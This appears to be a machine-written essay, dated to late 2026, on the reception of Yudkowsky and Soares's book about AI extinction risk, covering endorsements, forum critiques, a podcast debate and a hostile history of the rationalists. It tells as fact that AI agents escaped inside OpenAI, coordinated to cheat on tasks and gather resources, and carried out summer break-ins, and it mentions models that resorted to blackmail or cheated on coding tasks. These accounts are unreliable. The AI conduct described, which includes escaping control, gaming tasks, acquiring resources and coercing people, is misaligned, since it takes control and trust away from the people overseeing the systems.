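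These people agree about little else, so the list is good evidence that the book reached well beyond one political camp. Only Bengio's praise helps much in judging whether the book's argument about AI is sound.

MIRI had already collected support from people with national security experience. Its *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* includes Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security, and R. P. Eddy, who served on Bill Clinton's National Security Council. In *Warnings* (2017), Eddy and his co-author asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern-day Cassandra and left the question open. Eddy's endorsement suggests that he has since become more convinced, though he already knew the argument.

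The anniversary post first reviews the year's events, from agents that automate hours of software work to Anthropic's Mythos model and the summer's break-ins, and then considers how the book has aged. Yudkowsky and his co-authors say the first escapes inside OpenAI happened in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

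This fits the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources. But the agents were cheating on tasks, not trying to kill anyone, and people could still shut them down. The book's main prediction is about a system that nobody can shut down, and the events of one summer can't test that.

MIRI summarizes its history in a statement that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed in autumn 2026. It says it has been warning about extinction "for over two decades" and that the danger has become known in the policy world "only recently". The first claim is roughly true, counting from *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but the institute still hoped to build a friendly AI itself for years afterward, and it put less effort into public outreach from 2013 until 2023. The second claim is harder to accept, because the British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, after months in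 which politicians had discussed extinction.

Writers have told different stories about the same two decades. Roose describes Yudkowsky as preaching to anyone who will listen. Watkins describes him as influencing some of the world's most powerful people through blogging and fan fiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) describes him as trying "with little luck" to make the public see the urgency. Watkins and the Los Angeles Times could both be right, since he influenced a few hundred people in technology long before most voters had heard of him.

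Yudkowsky credited Coxon, not himself, with the breakthrough. According to the Los Angeles Times, he named 8 September after Coxon, wishing a happy Coxon Day "to all who will one day celebrate it".

Soares also thinks opinion has moved towards him. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he writes that a "slightly weaker version" of his view has gone mainstream among AI researchers, who now think rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Many researchers do accept a figure like that. But Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, which is a much stronger claim. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably want better safety research and strict rules, while someone who expects extinction has much less reason to consider anything short of a ban.

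### Forum reviewers who reject the book

Some insiders who respect Yudkowsky still criticize his arguments. One reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked forward to the book because he considered Yudkowsky the founder of AI safety. He expected a clear explanation of how modern AI works and why so many experts are afraid of it, but he found the book vague and abstract, with little about current systems and only one example of how people are trying to make them safe. It also didn't convince him that training always leaves an AI with goals its makers didn't want.

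The reviewer argued that nearly all living things have normal preferences, so an AI probably would too. A commenter replied that people call eating ice cream normal only because humans like it. The reviewer admitted that he had put the point badly and fell back on a weaker claim, that an AI might have odd preferences without having extremely bizarre ones. That is reasonable, but not very reassuring unless the odd preferences are also harmless.

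Another forum user reposted a much harsher essay by three founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that the AI safety community has no central argument but does have "a central figure", Yudkowsky, so they treat his book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom. This is a sensible choice, but refuting the book would not settle the cases that Bostrom, Hinton and others make.

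Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison everyone. The suspicion could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

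In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler or encouraged delusions, and they take this behaviour as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings, which a model could have learned from human writing. That may well be right about the source. But as a forum commenter pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous, so a system could be a threat without being alien.

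Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every part of a neural network directly, so they think it is more like raising a child. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This argument weakens the comparison with evolution, but upbringing doesn't always work, and nobody has yet raised a mind that could outwit all its teachers.

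The two sides disagree most about whether engineers will have time to learn from their mistakes. In the book, safety measures have to work the first time, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI is hard to control but can't take over the world, and they describe Microsoft in roughly the same way. Developers could use that time to find and fix faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

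The break-ins of summer 2026, after the essay came out, support each side in part. They show that AI can become hard to control before it becomes unstoppable, as Barnett and colleagues expected, but also that years of fixing faults had not made the newest agents reliably obedient.

Barnett and colleagues end by calling the book's method closer to theology than science. Metz had compared the rationalists' meetings and rituals with a religion, but this comparison is about how Yudkowsky and Soares reason. They predict the end of the world from long chains of abstract argument about beings that don't exist yet. The comparison with their reasoning is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the two are right. Still, as another commenter said, some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, in which case a lack of evidence from weaker ones would prove little.

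A swarm of real AI agents persuaded one forum member more than either side had, and finally made the danger feel close. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer remembers that Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" was frightening in 2022 but never felt quite real. The writer later came to prefer more moderate views and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book.

### Shapira and Elmore

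In October 2026 two campaigners argued about what the movement owes to Yudkowsky. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who founded PauseAI US. The group wants to pause the development of advanced AI, and Shapira volunteers for it, so the two agree on policy.

They also agree that the public mood had changed. Elmore took volunteers to meet congressional staff about four days after Coxon's posts and found the difference in their reception "wild". Shapira recalled that a few weeks earlier, staff who didn't know what Hugging Face was had joked about "face huggers". Soon afterwards they were asking how much money the government should give to AI safety. Campaigners aren't neutral judges of their own progress, but these are specific memories of recent meetings, and they fit Soares's account of his own meetings.

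Elmore was surprised by how quickly people simplified what had happened. In her view, pressure had been building for a long time and Coxon only added the last bit. Yet everyone now remembers his posts as the moment "when we were told", though she knew from her own meetings that many of them had heard the warning before. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, gives a similar account in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writing that many people had been "striking matches for years" on damp ground, which the events of 2026 then dried out. Understanding AI cites William Saunders, who told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Within weeks, people were already turning Coxon into another lone warner in front of others who had given the warning before him.

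Shapira and Elmore disagreed about Yudkowsky's early plans. One was his 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if it were better informed. He and MIRI later discussed a "pivotal act", a decisive step that the first group with a powerful enough AI could take to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Elmore calls this plan a coup. As she sees it, a small team at MIRI meant to build an AI and use it to change the whole world, and Yudkowsky has never asked himself whether that was acceptable.

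Shapira replied that consent was already part of the 2004 proposal, because the AI would carry out people's wishes. He also thinks Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to building the AI, but Elmore saw plenty of evidence that Yudkowsky would not.

Elmore has the better argument about consent. Correctly predicting what people would agree to is still different from asking them. Doctors who operate on a conscious patient without permission can't excuse themselves by saying the patient would have agreed if he had understood medicine better. Shapira could answer that a group facing extinction may not have time to ask everyone, as a doctor may not in an emergency. But that answer depends on how sure the group is of the danger, and the people who would have had to be sure would also have held the power.

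"Coup" is still a strong word for something that never came close to happening. MIRI did not build a superintelligence, and it now asks governments to agree on a treaty, which gives the public much more say than the original plan did. Elmore's criticism is therefore mainly about whether Yudkowsky's judgement deserves trust and less about what he asks for today.

Elmore's other complaint is that Yudkowsky's public behaviour makes her work harder by alienating the people her group needs to reach. Shapira answered that critics expect too much of someone who "laid the foundation" for the whole movement, and that campaigners should stop attacking one another. This doesn't really answer the complaint, since someone can found a movement and later embarrass it. But Elmore was also describing the most successful weeks her cause had ever had. If Yudkowsky's manner was doing damage, it didn't stop Congress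 from listening, though more people might have listened sooner to somebody else.

### Ian Duncan's counter-history

On the book's anniversary, Ian Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long and hostile history of the rationalists, on his personal website. He wrote it for people who had started to worry about AI because of Coxon, and he tells them that they can't judge the warning realistically until they know who is giving it. He says the loudest voices come from one internet subculture, about twenty-five years old, whose members now work in the AI labs, the safety institutes and the charities that fund AI safety research.

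Like Metz, Duncan describes a winter solstice celebration. In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall, with a live band and a choir of 28. The lights went out one by one, and at the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the crowd that he didn't think humanity was going to make it. Arnold helps run LessWrong and has described himself as a kind of "village priest". Duncan also uses religious language in the section headings "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles".

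Duncan is right that these connections matter to readers who rely on experts. When an Anthropic researcher, a charity and a safety institute all give the same warning, it may be closer to one opinion than three independent ones if their staff learned it from the same essays.

The history is much less useful for judging the argument itself. One would expect people who believe the world may end to hold a sad ceremony, whether or not they have good reasons for the belief. The warning also has supporters outside the subculture, including Hinton and many of the academics who answered surveys about AI risk. Duncan wants to reduce Yudkowsky's authority, but calling him a prophet with apostles gives him an even more central role than his admirers do.

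### What insiders do with the coverage

Coverage could affect how insiders tell their story in three ways. They could borrow its wording, cite it as proof that people take them seriously, or describe themselves in contrast to it.

Examples of insiders borrowing journalists' language are hard to find. The clearest is in the anniversary post, where Yudkowsky and his co-authors use the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of OpenAI's agents as a series of secret AI "civilizations". The word makes the agents sound organised and almost human, which suits the book's argument. But it describes the machines, and there is no comparable case of insiders taking their description of Yudkowsky from a journalist. Journalists seem to have taken the word "founder" from insiders.

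People inside AI safety openly use press coverage as proof of standing. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said the book had made "a pretty significant splash", reaching number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and making Audible's and the New Yorker's lists of the best books of the year. Donors who paid for a publicity campaign have good reason to ask whether the book sold. But the same facts can mislead other readers, because a book can be a bestseller without being correct.

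Insiders also push back against the coverage. Davis spent hours questioning Metz about his article on the rationalists, and Alexander wrote an essay disputing the idea that AI safety is a corporate plot. In October 2026 Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *AI #189* that opponents were trying to halt the shift in opinion mainly through personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, with effective altruism as their main target. He has a point about attacks that ignore the argument. But insiders now want voters and governments to trust their judgement and act on it before anyone can prove them right, so they should expect questions about who they are.
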